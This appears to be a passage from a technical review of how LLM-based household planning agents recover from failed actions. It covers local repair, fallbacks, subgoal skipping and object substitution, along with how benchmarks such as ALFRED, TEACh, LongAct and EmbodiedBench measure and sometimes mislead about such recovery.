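*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains failures by giving each subgoal its own ReAct agent. An agent can act, reason in writing, or split its subgoal into smaller ones and start an agent for each. It can combine the smaller subgoals as a sequence, in which all must succeed in order, or as a fallback, in which agents try alternatives until one works. For example, if one agent fails to find a pudding in the kitchen, another searches the living room, and the part of the plan that puts the pudding on the coffee table doesn't change.

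They tested this on 100 household tasks in VirtualHome, which often involve several rooms. With Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, their agent completed 61% of the tasks, compared with 31% for ReAct. Both agents had a shared memory of where they had seen objects, and without it they completed 48% and 26%.

The fallbacks accounted for a large part of the gain. When the agents could only arrange subgoals in sequence, success fell from 61% to 46%, and with Llama 3.1 70B it fell from 58% to 36%. A sequence fails as soon as one of its parts fails, so the agents had no planned alternative to try. The rest of the gain may come more from splitting up the task than from recovering from failures, since each agent reads a shorter history and sees past examples that match its own subgoal.

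On ALFRED, where tasks are shorter and stay in one room, the gains were smaller. In unfamiliar rooms, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 32.4% to 37.0% and Qwen 2.5 72B from 39.1% to 39.8%. The method is also slower. On 19 tasks that all the compared systems completed, it took 199 seconds per task with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 109 for ReAct.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't revise its subgoals if the agent splits a task into the wrong ones. Only four of the 39 failures they examined came from a missing or wrong subgoal, but a fallback can't help in those cases because it tries other ways to carry out the same subgoals.

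### When the cause lies outside the repaired steps

Local repair fails if the planner rewrites the wrong steps. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *PLAN-AND-PATCH*. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each to write plans and to fill a gap in a failed plan without changing the text around it. One was a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in flexible order, and the other wrote from left to right, as most language models do. A separate model executed the plans and chose which steps to rewrite.

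In ALFWorld, the diffusion model's first plans succeeded 44.0% of the time and the left-to-right model's 45.5%. When a stronger model chose the faulty steps by comparing the failed plan with a correct one, the diffusion model repaired 28.4% of the failed plans and the left-to-right model 27.7%. A household agent has no correct plan to compare with. When the executing model chose the steps from the history of what had happened, the repair rates were 14.3% and 17.5%, on a slightly smaller set of failures. Over the same 175 failures from ALFWorld and a crafting game, choosing from the history lowered the diffusion model's repair rate by 12 percentage points and the left-to-right model's by 8.6.

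Kumar and colleagues also give the success rate after one repair, 59.9% and 60.6% in ALFWorld, and attribute it to repairs chosen from the history. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If 44.0% of plans succeed at first and the planner repairs 28.4% of the others, the total is

$$0.440 + 0.560 \times 0.284 = 0.599,$$

which is the reported figure, but 28.4% is the repair rate with a correct plan at hand. The other model's figure works out the same way. With the rates for repairs chosen from the history, the totals would be about 52% and 55%, which are better estimates of what an agent could achieve on its own.

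Many of the plans may not have needed repair. In 103 of the 106 ALFWorld failures where the researchers could identify the step at which execution stopped, that step was identical to the one in the correct plan. When Claude Sonnet 5 executed the same plans in place of the small model, 96.3% of the diffusion model's plans succeeded, so most of the failures came from the small model's execution. Some of the repairs may also have worked only because the executing model, whose choices involve chance, got a second try. The researchers did not rerun the unrepaired plans to check this.

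The experiment restarted each repaired plan from the task's initial state, so it did not test whether an agent could continue from the point of failure. To continue, the agent needs a repair that leaves its finished steps unchanged. Only 40% of the diffusion model's repaired ALFWorld plans, and 38% of the other model's, were readable and left every finished step unchanged. The others would have needed something like the reversal in *SDA-PLANNER*.

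A simulation that did not involve household tasks suggests why repair should often begin somewhere other than the visible error. Song and Cai (2027), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, built artificial graphs of decisions in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. They introduced errors early in each graph and let them spread, and the largest error often appeared far from its source. Correcting only the largest error left an average squared error of 185.2 after 32 further steps. Their method corrects a connected group of about eight decisions, chosen because correcting them should do most to stop the spread, and it left an error of 6.3.

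They also asked GPT-4o-mini to identify the decision that caused the failure. It was right 50% of the time when it saw the selected group, 24% when it saw the whole graph and 0.7% when it saw only the decision with the largest error. The test favoured the method, because the researchers spread the errors according to much the same model that the method uses to choose its group. The dependency graph in *SDA-PLANNER* serves a similar purpose in a kitchen, and it would be more accurate because people can write down which action needs an empty hand.

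### When the step has become impossible

Sometimes no sequence of steps will make the failed action work, as when a salad recipe calls for lettuce and the home has none. A planner that can change only one step may then substitute something else, and the result may not be what the person asked for.

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, tested a recovery method that includes such substitutions. They used TEACh, a set of long household tasks in AI2-THOR where the agent has to work out the task from a conversation between two people. People needed 117 actions per task on average. When a subgoal fails, a language model answers a series of questions:

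1. Does the task still need this subgoal? If not, the agent skips it.
2. Is a preceding step missing? If so, the agent does that step and tries the subgoal again.
3. Could another action or object achieve the same thing?
4. After the last step, if the task is still incomplete, what is missing?

With GPT-4o, the method completed 36.46% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 24.86% for the same initial plans without recovery. In unfamiliar rooms, the scores were 31.20% and 22.05%. A single long prompt that asked the model to reason about the failure step by step reached 30.93% in familiar rooms and 27.45% in unfamiliar ones, so dividing the job into questions helped. The results for recovery are stronger than those on ALFRED, but the baseline is easier to beat because it did nothing about failures.

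Substitutions contributed the least. Removing the substitution question lowered success in familiar rooms by about one point, to 35.35%. About half of the subgoals that reached this stage had failed because the agent couldn't find an object, and some of the proposed replacements didn't meet the goal. For a salad, the model suggested apples in place of lettuce, and for a task that required all the remote controls on one chair, it suggested a sofa. A person might accept the sofa, but TEACh counts it as a failure, and the planner has no information about which changes a person would accept. Builders could have the agent ask before it replaces an object that the instruction names.

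Skipping a subgoal carries a similar risk. It makes sense when the agent fails to clean a mug that is already clean. But GPT-4o rated 66% of failed subgoals as important, while Qwen2.5-7B rated only 25% as important. A planner that skips too readily can finish its plan with few failed actions but leave the task incomplete.

The missing-step question and the final check mattered most. Removing either one lowered success to 32.04%, and removing both lowered it to 25.96%, close to the score with no recovery. Among the tasks the final check made successful, 63% needed steps or objects that the original plan had left out. No local repair would have added them, because no action had failed. The researchers start this check when the task is still unsuccessful, which is easy to detect in a simulator, but a robot would have to judge it from what it can see.

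Farag and colleagues also counted why subgoals failed. The agent couldn't find the object in 41.1% of cases and was badly positioned in 32.2%. The three precondition errors they list, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand, made up only about 10%. This limits how much a better plan can help. In a sample of 30 subgoals that still failed after the agent carried out the suggested missing steps, the language model had got the preconditions wrong in only four. The agent lacked the object in 16, and the other ten failed for no reason visible in the agent's description of the scene.

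### When later steps depend on the same false belief

A repair can succeed at the failed step and still leave a bad plan. Let $\rho$ be the new steps, $\pi_{\text{rest}}$ the old steps that the planner keeps, and $\gamma(s,\pi)$ the state after executing plan $\pi$ from state $s$. The repair is good if $\rho$ followed by $\pi_{\text{rest}}$ is executable from the current state $s_t$ and reaches the goal $G$:

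$$G \subseteq \gamma(s_t,\ \rho \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $\Vert$ joins the two sequences. A planner that checks only $\rho$, as *SAGE* does, can miss a conflict with the steps it keeps. With a symbolic gate, checking the whole remaining plan costs almost nothing.

This check can't detect a false belief, because the planner runs it on its own estimate of the state. Suppose a breakfast plan takes milk, butter and jam from the kitchen fridge, but the household keeps all three in a second fridge in the garage. When "take milk" fails, a local repair sends the agent to the garage for the milk, but the rest of the plan still sends it to the kitchen for the butter and then the jam. Each of these steps fails and needs its own repair.

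The figures from *SAGE* suggest roughly when to stop repairing. At 1.18 calls per repair, three repairs take about 3.5 calls, which is within the range for rewriting the whole plan once. If three or more remaining subgoals depend on the same mistake, rewriting the rest of the plan would probably take no more calls than repairing each subgoal separately, and it would avoid the failed actions along the way. The planner can recognise such a case only if it has information about why the action failed. "The milk is not in this fridge" should lead it to recheck every step that takes something from that fridge, whereas "nothing happens" doesn't indicate that any other step is affected.

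## Testing a planner on long household tasks

Suppose two agents make a breakfast whose ingredients are all in the garage fridge. One fails to find an ingredient in the kitchen fridge three times and repairs its plan each time. The other fails there once, then gets everything from the garage. If both finish, both score 100% on success and on goal conditions. To tell them apart, a tester has to control what goes wrong and record how each agent responds.

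### Pairs of tasks that differ in one fact

The test can start with ordinary tasks in two versions that share the same room, instruction and starting position but differ in one fact, such as whether the microwave is free or running. Another useful pair has the fridge closed in one version and already open in the other, which catches a planner that opens every fridge without checking whether it is closed. A pair with a clean plate and a dirty one tests for latent failures. A classical planner should confirm that the altered version still has a solution, as Chen and colleagues did for DynAfford. However, DynAfford's static and dynamic tasks are not matched pairs, so the drop in success between them is hard to interpret.

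Pairs also reduce the effect of chance. Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $b$ the number of tasks that the planner completes only in the ordinary version, and $c$ the number that it completes only in the altered version. The drop in success is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With 100 pairs, $b=20$ and $c=5$, the drop is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.8 points. Two unrelated sets of 100 tasks with success rates of 60% and 45% would give the same drop with a standard error of 7.0 points. Here, pairing the tasks reduces the standard error about as much as doubling the number of tasks in each unrelated set would.

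When the planner fails the altered version, the tester should run it again with the room's true state described in the prompt. If the planner now succeeds, it can account for what a busy microwave prevents but couldn't detect that the microwave was busy. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on ADAPT by giving the agent true states.

### Failures in the middle of a task

Next, the tester makes something go wrong after the agent has finished part of the work. Some failures should be slips that a second try fixes, and others should be lasting obstacles, such as a door that stays stuck. A test with slips alone can't distinguish replanning from retrying, as the dumpling experiments by Qin and colleagues showed. The tester should also move objects the agent has already seen, so that the agent's record of the room becomes wrong.

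An agent that restarts its plan after every failure repeats one action if step 2 fails and 18 if step 19 fails, so a test that causes only early failures will miss most of the repeated work.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Supervision*, built DynamicEnvPlan to test planners on long household tasks. It runs in OmniGibson, a physics-based simulator of homes and other buildings, and is designed to introduce two disturbances per task. One changes the room before the planner chooses a step, for instance by closing a cabinet or switching on an appliance, and the other forces an action to fail. Both must be relevant to the task and leave it solvable.

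In the 16 test tasks that the planner completed both with and without the disturbances, the disturbances added an average of 1.4 actions to short plans and 2.0 to longer ones. This comparison leaves out tasks that failed because of a disturbance, so a tester should also report how many there were.

### Longer tasks made from shorter ones

*SAGE* made longer tasks by joining two or three that take place in the same room, which produced 74 new ones. Joining tasks is better than picking the longest ones in a dataset, because long tasks often involve different objects and actions as well as more steps.

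Success rates on the separate parts also provide a baseline for joined tasks. If a planner completes each of three parts 90% of the time, it should complete all three about $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time if length only adds chances to fail. A score well below 73% suggests that the planner is dropping goals or undoing its own work. A score above 73% can simply mean that failures cluster in the same hard rooms.

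### What to record

| Event | How to find it in the log |
|---|---|
| Refused action | The simulator reports failure. Record the unmet precondition if the simulator names it. |
| Repeated step | The agent attempts the same action on the same object, and nothing relevant has changed since the last attempt. |
| Undone step | The agent's own action makes a goal condition false after it had become true. |
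| Latent failure | An inspection at the end finds a problem, such as an open fridge, that triggered no error. |

With $G$ the set of goal conditions and $s_t$ the state after action $t$, the number of undone steps is

$$U = \sum_t \bigl|\,(G \cap s_{t-1}) \setminus s_t\,\bigr|,$$

leaving out changes that the tester caused. An agent that takes a mug back out of the cabinet and then returns it has $U=1$ and a perfect final score. Some undone steps are sensible, such as moving a plate to make room for another, so someone should read a sample of them.

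The log should also record why the planner chose each refused action. The planner may have had the relevant fact in its prompt and failed to use it, which is a planning error. It may have misread the camera image, or observed the fact earlier and lost it from memory. Or the fact may have been impossible to observe. Few published tests sort refused actions this way.

### What each score leaves out

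Step success, the share of attempted actions that the simulator accepts, does not measure whether the agent reaches the goal. When *SAGE* tested its small models in ALFWorld, every step was executable, but at most 4% of tasks succeeded.

Full success gives the same zero to an agent that missed one condition and an agent that did nothing. Goal-condition success distinguishes the two but doesn't identify the cause of a failure. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that such scores can mix errors of understanding, perception, navigation and manipulation.

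*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFRED task that required putting a bar of soap in the object named "BathtubBasin". A DeepSeek model cleaned the soap but put it in a different object, named "Bathtub". The simulator accepted the action, and the model finished with one of three goal conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin and completed the task.

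Path-length weighting lowers the score of a run that is longer than the demonstration. This penalizes detours and needless repetition, but it is only fair if the demonstration fits the situation. Suppose a task takes 40 actions when the microwave is free, and an agent correctly spends 20 more waiting for a busy one. Its perfect run scores 67% against the 40-action demonstration, so the altered version of each task needs its own demonstration. The weighting also gives zero to every failed run, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped at once from one that circled the kitchen for 400 steps.

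Counting steps only in successful runs, as Yuan and colleagues do, is riskier. On their measure, a half-trained version of their planner was slightly more efficient than the finished one (1.00 compared with 1.08), although it completed 48% of the test tasks and the finished planner completed 76%. The half-trained version probably looked efficient because it completed mostly the easier tasks.

Model calls per recovery measure how much computation a repair takes, but the result depends on what counts as a recovery. Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested models on CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm has to reach five goals in a row by running code that the model writes. The code failed at some point in 65 episodes. The model got working code running again in 62 of them but reached all five goals in only three, so the recovery rate is 95% if recovery means running working code again and 5% if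 it means reaching all five goals. A fair count includes every model call until the task ends, including calls in failed recoveries. Calls also vary in length, so the tester should record tokens too.

The share of the old plan that survives replanning is a simpler measure of plan stability and, like the distance between plans, is only useful alongside success. It ignores added steps, so a planner that keeps the whole old plan and pads it with useless steps still scores 100%. The tester should also report the number of steps added.

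### LongAct

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a set of 300 tasks in computer-generated homes with several rooms. Each task combines about nine goals, such as setting up a desk for study with a laptop, a mug of pens and a cup of coffee. People typically need more than 500 steps per task, and agents often take over 2,000. The score is based on a checklist of where objects should be and what state they should be in.

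The researchers also built an agent called HoloMind. It splits the instruction into goals, works out which depend on which, and remembers where it has seen objects. A module called the Critic reviews each step and has the agent continue, make a small adjustment or replan.

| Who did the tasks | Goal-condition success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
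| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |
| A person using keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |

If GPT-5 had met each of nine conditions independently 59% of the time, it would have completed about 1% of tasks rather than 16%. The conditions it met must therefore be concentrated in some tasks, presumably the easier ones. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

Removing the Critic cut Qwen3-VL-32B's goal-condition success from 51.2% to 29.2% and raised the number of times it handled objects from 29 to 222 per task. The increase in handling suggests that the agent was repeating failed actions. The agent lost both its error detection and its means of choosing a response, so the experiment doesn't show which loss mattered.

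Removing the module that splits tasks into goals lowered full success only from 15.0% to 12.2%. The percentages in these comparisons are consistent with 107 tasks, not 300, so the difference is three tasks. The drop in goal-condition success, from 51.2% to 32.6%, is better evidence that splitting the task helped.

LongAct did not separate failed preconditions from other errors. A language model sorted 301 failed checklist items into errors of execution (46.3%), task planning (27.7%) and perception or memory (26.0%). The agents received correct depth measurements and object outlines, which made perception much easier, but they still picked the wrong object or forgot where one was. In one run, the agent couldn't slice a loaf because the bread wasn't resting on a surface. This is clearly an unmet precondition, but it could be classified as either a planning or an execution error.

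### DynamicEnvPlan

Yuan and colleagues used their disturbances to train a planner as well as to test it. GPT-5.4 proposed each action, the tool disturbed the room or the action, and a corrector that could read the simulator's true state approved or replaced the proposal. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on the approved and corrected steps, first to teach it the tasks and then with the disturbances added. At test time the planner ran without the corrector.

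| Planner | Tasks completed, out of 21 | Recovery score | Repeated invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 7 (33%) | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| After the first stage | 10 (48%) | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| After both stages | 16 (76%) | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 (67%) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 (76%) | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The small model completed as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and was much better at resuming work after an invalid action. The recovery score counts an invalid action as recovered only if the whole task later succeeds, so it partly depends on the success rate. But that can't explain the difference in recovery scores, because both models completed the same number of tasks.

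The test had only 21 tasks, so small differences mean little. In a separate run for another experiment, the fully trained planner completed 14 tasks instead of 16. The comparison of training data is more convincing. Yuan and colleagues started from the same first-stage model and used the same amount of further training each time. Success was 33% with undisturbed examples, 43% with disturbed examples without corrections, and 76% with disturbed examples that included corrections, so most of the gain came from showing the model what to do after a failure.

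The planner also needed a short-term memory. When the researchers removed the record of its last five steps, it completed no tasks. When they instead removed the map of the room and the list of how objects relate, it still completed 52% of them.

The paper's title mentions long-horizon planning, but its four longest test tasks need only six to nine high-level actions each. The trained planner completed three of them. SIMMER's recipes, by comparison, average about 27 actions. The results are good evidence of how well the planner recovers from failed actions, but weak evidence of how well it handles long tasks.

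Yuan and colleagues only partly separated failed preconditions from other errors. They found that training reduced invalid actions from 2.14 to 0.71 per task, excluding failures they had deliberately caused. They did not sort these actions by cause, so an invalid action might come from a misread image, a forgotten change or a planning mistake. However, they sorted the corrections made while generating the training data, and about 40% dealt with infeasible actions or unmet preconditions.

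### WorldLines

A household robot also has to remember what happened on earlier days. In *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated several days of family life, with conversations, moved objects and changed appliance settings. They wrote 310 questions about these histories and 21 planning tasks that depend on them.

In one example, Bob sets the weekend coffee routine to 08:30. Two days later he sets the kitchen timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 07:00. Asked what the mistaken setting was, an agent using the memory system Mem0 answered 08:30, which came from the related but separate coffee event. A planner with such a memory could choose an action whose precondition is not met, even if it reads every image correctly.

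Every memory system passed what it retrieved to the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so differences in the answers came from memory. A-mem, the strongest existing system overall, found a relevant session for 84% of the questions but only 36% of the events needed to answer them. ObsMem, the researchers' own system, found a relevant session for 88% of the questions and 54% of the events. It keeps a history of each object's state and notes whether the robot saw a change, heard about it from someone, or might have missed a later one.

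Unlike LongAct, WorldLines scores preconditions separately from memory. On the planning tasks, which need 7.6 actions on average, ObsMem scored 0.70 for precondition validity and 0.69 for use of memory, compared with 0.58 and 0.52 for A-mem. These scores are an automatic judge's ratings of written plans, so they don't measure task success. A plan that meets most of its preconditions can still stop at the first one it breaks. The researchers checked this judge against people on 80 answers to memory questions, not on plans.

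### EmbodiedBench and current models

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of ALFRED with 300 tasks in six groups of 50. One group has long tasks, which typically need more than 15 high-level actions. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), all 300 tasks come from ALFRED's familiar rooms, so an agent trained on ALFRED may have seen the same kitchens.

In 2025, GPT-4o completed 54% of the long ALFRED tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash each completed 58%. Yang and colleagues call long-horizon planning the most challenging skill. This matches their results in Habitat, their other household simulator, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of basic tasks and 58% of long ones. But on ALFRED, GPT-4o did worse on tasks that required identifying objects by appearance (46%) than on long ones.

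Later agents have scored much higher. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) reports that the best agents with extra tools averaged 92% on ALFRED tasks and 77% on Habitat. The tools added only one point on long ALFRED tasks and nothing on long Habitat tasks. The ALFRED average is now close to 100%, which leaves little room to compare strong planners.

Yang and colleagues came closer than LongAct to separating planning from perception. They examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures on the ALFRED tasks and attributed 22% of errors to invalid actions, 23% to missing steps and 4% to perception. These categories still don't isolate unmet preconditions, because a missing step often makes a later action invalid. Perception also had little chance to affect the results, because GPT-4o scored about the same without images (58.0%) as with them (56.3%).

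The tests by Huang, Zhao and colleagues distinguish better between current models. They included 40 ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, with one attempt per task. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30, OpenAI's Astra completed 29, and three models with downloadable weights completed between four and eight each. The researchers traced individual failures in detail, but they did not report in their main results how many preconditions failed across tasks.

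Planners should be compared in the same set-up, because scores can differ between set-ups. *EmbodiSkill* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash completed 82.1% of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, while Albinhassan and colleagues measured 50.8% for the same model used as a direct policy. Differences in the information available to the model probably explain much of the gap.

### Tests that mislead

Retries can hide bad plans. *VestaBench* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 BEHAVIOR tasks with added safety requirements. When the model wrote its whole plan at once, 42% of the plans ran and 32% succeeded. When it chose one action at a time, it completed 60% of the tasks. With written reasoning, a stronger model as critic and up to three rounds of replanning, it reached 84%. The 84% measures the whole system, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence of good planning. The 32% is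 also misleading, because one bad step made an otherwise good plan count as a complete failure. Reporting the first attempt and the final result together avoids both problems.

A simulator can also do part of the planner's job. The prompt published by Yuan and colleagues describes an input field that can show which nearby objects the planner can reach for which action. A planner that reads this field doesn't have to work out reachability. EmbodiedBench provides less information. It lists the 171 to 298 skills available in a room, but the list is the same whether the fridge is open or closed. This prevents naming errors, but the planner still has to work out whether each action's preconditions are met.

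Manual resets, like the one in the *SDA-PLANNER* experiments, remove the main cost of starting over, which is coping with a half-finished task.

Easy tasks can make every method look equally good. In *SAGE*'s original set, every strong baseline solved 52% of the task instances, and with one model, *SAGE* scored 0.870 while the best baseline scored 0.878. On the joined tasks, *SAGE* led by 0.06 to 0.23. "Solved" is generous here, because the measure was the share of expected objects that a plan touched. Tasks that no method solves don't help compare methods either, and Huang, Zhao and colleagues found 15 of those among 157 planning tasks.

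Goal checkers can be wrong, as the automatic one in the *SAGE* experiments was. Before testing any planner, the tester should spend a few minutes running the checker on the reference plans, which should all pass, and on an empty plan, which should fail.

Finally, a cap on failures or steps can end a run that was going well. ALFRED's limit on failed actions can stop an agent that keeps trying a busy microwave before it is free. EmbodiedBench allows 30 steps, which leaves only ten spare in a task that needs 20. In one test by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, a DeepSeek model ran out of decisions with 89 simulator steps left. Testers should report how many episodes hit each cap and rerun those episodes with a larger allowance to show how many agents were stuck and how many only needed more time.
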